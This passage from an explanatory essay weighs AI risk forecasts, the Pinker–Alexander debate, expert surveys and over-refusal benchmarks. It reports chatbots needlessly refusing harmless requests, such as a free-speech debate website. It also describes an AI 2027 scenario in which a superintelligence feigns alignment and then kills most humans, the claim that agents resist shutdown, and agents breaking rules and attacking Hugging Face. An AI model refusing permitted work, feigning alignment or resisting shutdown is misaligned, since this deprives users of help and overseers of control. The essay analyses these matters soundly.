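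A pause could still have been a poor precaution. Amodei's criticism was that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach anyone much about alignment, which implies that r was close to zero. That seems right for laboratory research but less so for the protocols. Companies could have drafted those before they had a dangerous model, though they could also have done so without a pause.

In May 2023, Altman and Hinton signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It included no date or probability, so it can't turn out to be wrong as a forecast either.

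Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are easier to score. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI soon overtakes its makers. The group thought 2027 was the most likely year for this, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In the months after GPT-5's disappointing release that August, most of the safety advocates who spoke to Obsolete said they expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before. The researcher Jeffrey Ladish welcomed the delay, saying "Thank God we have more time."

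Safety researchers may have moved in the wrong direction. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as a year earlier. According to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), the AI Futures Project then brought its forecast forward by five months. It now expects AI to surpass human AI researchers by 2027, and gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be capable of automating all white-collar work before 2028. Eli Lifland, one of its founders, said he was very worried that humanity "might no longer be in control" within three to twelve months. The first two forecasts are specific enough to be proved wrong, but Lifland's statement is harder to disprove because it only describes what "might" happen.

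Safety researchers have also underestimated progress. In early 2022, alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, reputedly the field's most alarmed researcher, gave it 16 percent or a little more. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Obsolete that people in AI had long expected AGI to be many decades away, but that most now expected it within a few years to twenty years.

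Some older warnings have also come true in a mild form. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did harm without malice, like the paperclip machine in Bostrom's thought experiment.

People who worried about AI have a better record of predicting the speed of its progress than those who told them not to worry, and their mistaken forecasts were often too cautious. But a forecaster can be right that AI will soon outperform mathematicians and still be wrong that it will kill people. The record on harm so far consists of a few near misses over many otherwise uneventful years.

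### Steven Pinker's case against doom

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has argued since at least 2018 that people exaggerate the threat of extinction from AI. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined, because he thinks debates reward clever put-downs, and gave his reasons in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). Alexander answered them in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. In November Pinker returned to the subject at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

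The November essay opens with one of the endings of *AI 2027*. A superintelligence waits until people believe it is aligned, and helps to cure most diseases and end poverty. It then decides that humans are in its way and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. Pinker also cites Alexander's own odds of extinction, which have ranged from one in five to one in three, and remarks that 2027 was about six weeks away. The remark is a little unfair, because the killing happens in 2030, so a peaceful 2027 wouldn't refute the scenario.

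Pinker's best-developed objection is that such stories misunderstand intelligence by treating it as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that its successors will be more intelligent still and will at some point surpass people. He cites research in which a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in AI models' scores on any given benchmark. He also recalls a 2017 joke paper which argued that machines could never be larger than humans because every object is big in some ways and small in others, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

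Pinker's past underestimates of AI also support Alexander's case. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome GPT-3's failure at simple sums, such as adding one trophy to two, and in 2023 he doubted that AI would "improve exponentially". GPT-4 got the trophy sum right. By the time Alexander wrote his reply, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. Pinker admits in his letter that he underestimated what language models would be able to do.

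Alexander has the stronger argument on this point. Human scientists also depend on experiments, so depending on them can't keep a machine below their level. But the need for experiments might slow a superintelligence considerably, which would give people more time to notice that something was wrong.

Pinker also thinks the scenarios confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. The standard answer from safety researchers is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that even an agent with no desire for power has reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown, because both help it reach almost any goal.

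Arepo (2026) disputes that answer in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, a post that first appeared on the effective altruists' own forum. Arepo argues that the idea is too vague to predict much, and that sweeping predictions based on reasoning alone rarely come true. Arepo disclaims any expertise, but the complaint about vagueness seems fair. There is good evidence that AI agents sometimes break rules to finish a task, but far less that any sufficiently advanced agent will try to take control from people. Singal describes one of the agents in the July attack asking another to accept "permadeath" for the good of the group, which is hard to reconcile with a universal drive to survive.

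Pinker also objects to the form of the argument. In remarks reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he described it as a chain of abstract reasoning with "one dubious assumption after another". Each uncertain step makes the conclusion less likely. If a scenario needs six steps and each has an 80 percent chance, the whole scenario has a 26 percent chance. If each step has a 50 percent chance, that falls to less than 2 percent.

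The usual reply is that more than one chain of events could lead to AI killing everyone. In *How Could AI Kill All Humans?* (Astral Codex Ten, December 2026), Alexander describes three: a biological attack, self-replicating molecular machines, and a long wait while people gradually hand over their jobs and decisions. He concedes that an AI that killed everyone at once in a biological attack would lose the power stations that keep it running, and that the molecular machines may be physically impossible. The third needs no exotic technology, but people would have to ignore warning signs for years. Alexander thinks they would, for fear of losing to China.

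Pinker distrusts the numbers as well. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, he and Shermer (2026) discussed where such precise-sounding odds come from. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* calls the practice "bullshitting and spitballing". It adds, citing Marcus, a long-time critic of the AI industry, that most people inside the companies who predict extinction know very little about the fields in which they imagine it starting. This is a good objection to the numbers, but it doesn't justify putting the risk at zero, and Marcus doesn't do that. He thought Jacob Coxon's warning was plausible, though it exaggerated the timing.

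Warnings might also do harm themselves, which would add to C. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker cited a survey from four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looked so grim that "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love". *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* reproduces the passage and disputes it. The survey found that gloom and withdrawal are correlated, but it can't show that warnings cause either. Most people who work on AI risk took up the work because the warnings frightened them, so warnings don't always lead to withdrawal.

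In his letter, Pinker names bioterrorism, cyber-attacks and poorly constrained AI agents as real dangers, and recommends careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. Amodei had asked for much the same two weeks earlier. Pinker thinks extinction is very unlikely but gives smaller losses a higher probability, and that risk alone can justify independent testing. He and Alexander disagree more about measures that make sense mainly if extinction is a serious possibility, such as the international agreements to slow AI down that Alexander favours.

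### What surveys of experts have found

The estimates in the news come mostly from people known for giving them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists several, including 20 percent from Yoshua Bengio, 46 percent from Christiano, and more than 80 percent from Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. Like Elon Musk's figure, many of these are undated and share no agreed definition of "doom". In surveys, at least, all respondents answer the same question.

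Field sent a survey to 1,090 people and got 111 replies. Most of the recipients had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Only about ten were safety researchers, most of whom came through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

The answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They wanted AGI sooner, and they tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always switch off any that misbehaved. Others saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself, and they wanted more caution.

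The share of these experts who seemed to think safety researchers overcautious depended on how the question was worded. Forty-three percent agreed that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated", but 77 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, so at least a fifth held both views. Only 17 percent agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. People in industry rejected that statement slightly more firmly than safety researchers did, but the groups were too small for the difference to mean much.

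Many respondents barely knew the theory they were judging. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 33 percent knew as little about the alignment problem. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, which doesn't match the full results.) The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field infers that better explanation would help, which may be right, but people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary, and someone can reject homeopathy without knowing its technical terms. The safety researchers knew somewhat less about ordinary machine learning than the other respondents did.

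Only one in ten people invited replied, and those with strong feelings about AI risk may have been more likely to answer. A much larger survey of AI researchers in 2023 found an average estimate of 14.4 percent for extinction or something similarly permanent within a century. A minority of very high answers pulled the average above the median, which was 5 percent. Forecasting tournaments produce lower figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which subject experts put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent, while "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-range questions, put it at about 0.4 percent.

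If a precaution were worth taking only if the risk were above 2 percent, the experts would support it and the superforecasters would not. Neither group has a track record of forecasting human extinction that anyone could check.

Saeri and colleagues ran a newer study in late 2025, in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. The study used the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings, see one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations carried on as they were. The highest figure, 21.5 percent, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design.

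"Catastrophic" here covers much more than extinction. It includes any event that causes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is the scale of one very bad hurricane. The risks also overlap heavily. If the 18 dangers were independent and each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be about 85 percent, and few of the experts can have meant that. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of what the panel believes, not as measured frequencies.

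Unusually, the experts in the study estimated r as well as p. They still put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities above 10 percent with what the study calls pragmatic mitigations in place, so they expected those measures to remove at most about half of the risk. Halving a 21.5 percent chance of the minimum $100 billion loss is worth about $10.8 billion. On these experts' figures, precautions that halved the risk could cost $10 billion and still pay for themselves, even if the catastrophe killed nobody. Critics who think the experts are too pessimistic can redo the calculation with their own estimates.

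### Chatbots that refuse harmless requests

Most people who find AI safety excessive have probably had a chatbot refuse a harmless request and never read a forecast of human extinction. Researchers call this kind of refusal over-refusal. It concerns how companies tune their products and is a separate issue from extinction risk.

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 models that anyone can download refused harmless requests and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones, using more than seven million pairs of prompts and responses. The table shows five of their results, from a test whose harmless prompts deliberately resemble dangerous ones, so refusal rates in ordinary use would be lower.

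| Model | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless requests had almost no correlation with the rate of answering harmful ones unsafely. Airavata, an Indian model, refused two-fifths of the harmless requests and still answered more than a tenth of the harmful ones unsafely. Qwen did well on both measures. Models like Airavata turn away people with harmless requests and gain little safety by doing so.

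Some of the refusals are absurd. Llama-3-8B refused to help a user set up a website for debates about free speech. When another user wrote about being proud to be Jewish, it declined to respond in case its answer seemed discriminatory. A later version, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16 percent of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Meanwhile, some models were noticeably worse at blocking abuse of people with disabilities. Both critics of "woke AI" and ethics researchers could object to these results.

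Most of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones seem to do much better. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol, on 7,664 prompts from ten public collections. Their scores on the classic tests of over-refusal were close to perfect. But developers have had those tests for years and may have tuned their models to pass them, so a user with an unusual question could still be refused needlessly.

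Biologists are among the people most likely to have legitimate requests refused, because their ordinary work can resemble preparation for an attack. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 models on 141 biological research prompts, plus 15 dangerous ones that a model should refuse at least 95 percent of the time. It concludes that ranking models by how often they refuse puts them in the wrong order. A model that refuses would-be poisoners can have the same refusal rate as one that refuses vaccine researchers.

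The cost-benefit test also applies to individual refusals. Suppose a needless refusal costs a user $10 in wasted time, and a helpful answer to a would-be attacker adds $10 million of expected harm. Refusing is worthwhile if more than one in a million of the people who ask that question are attackers. A question about growing a dangerous pathogen could well meet that threshold, while a question about a debating website falls far short of it. If the answer to the pathogen question is already in standard textbooks, though, refusing achieves nothing.
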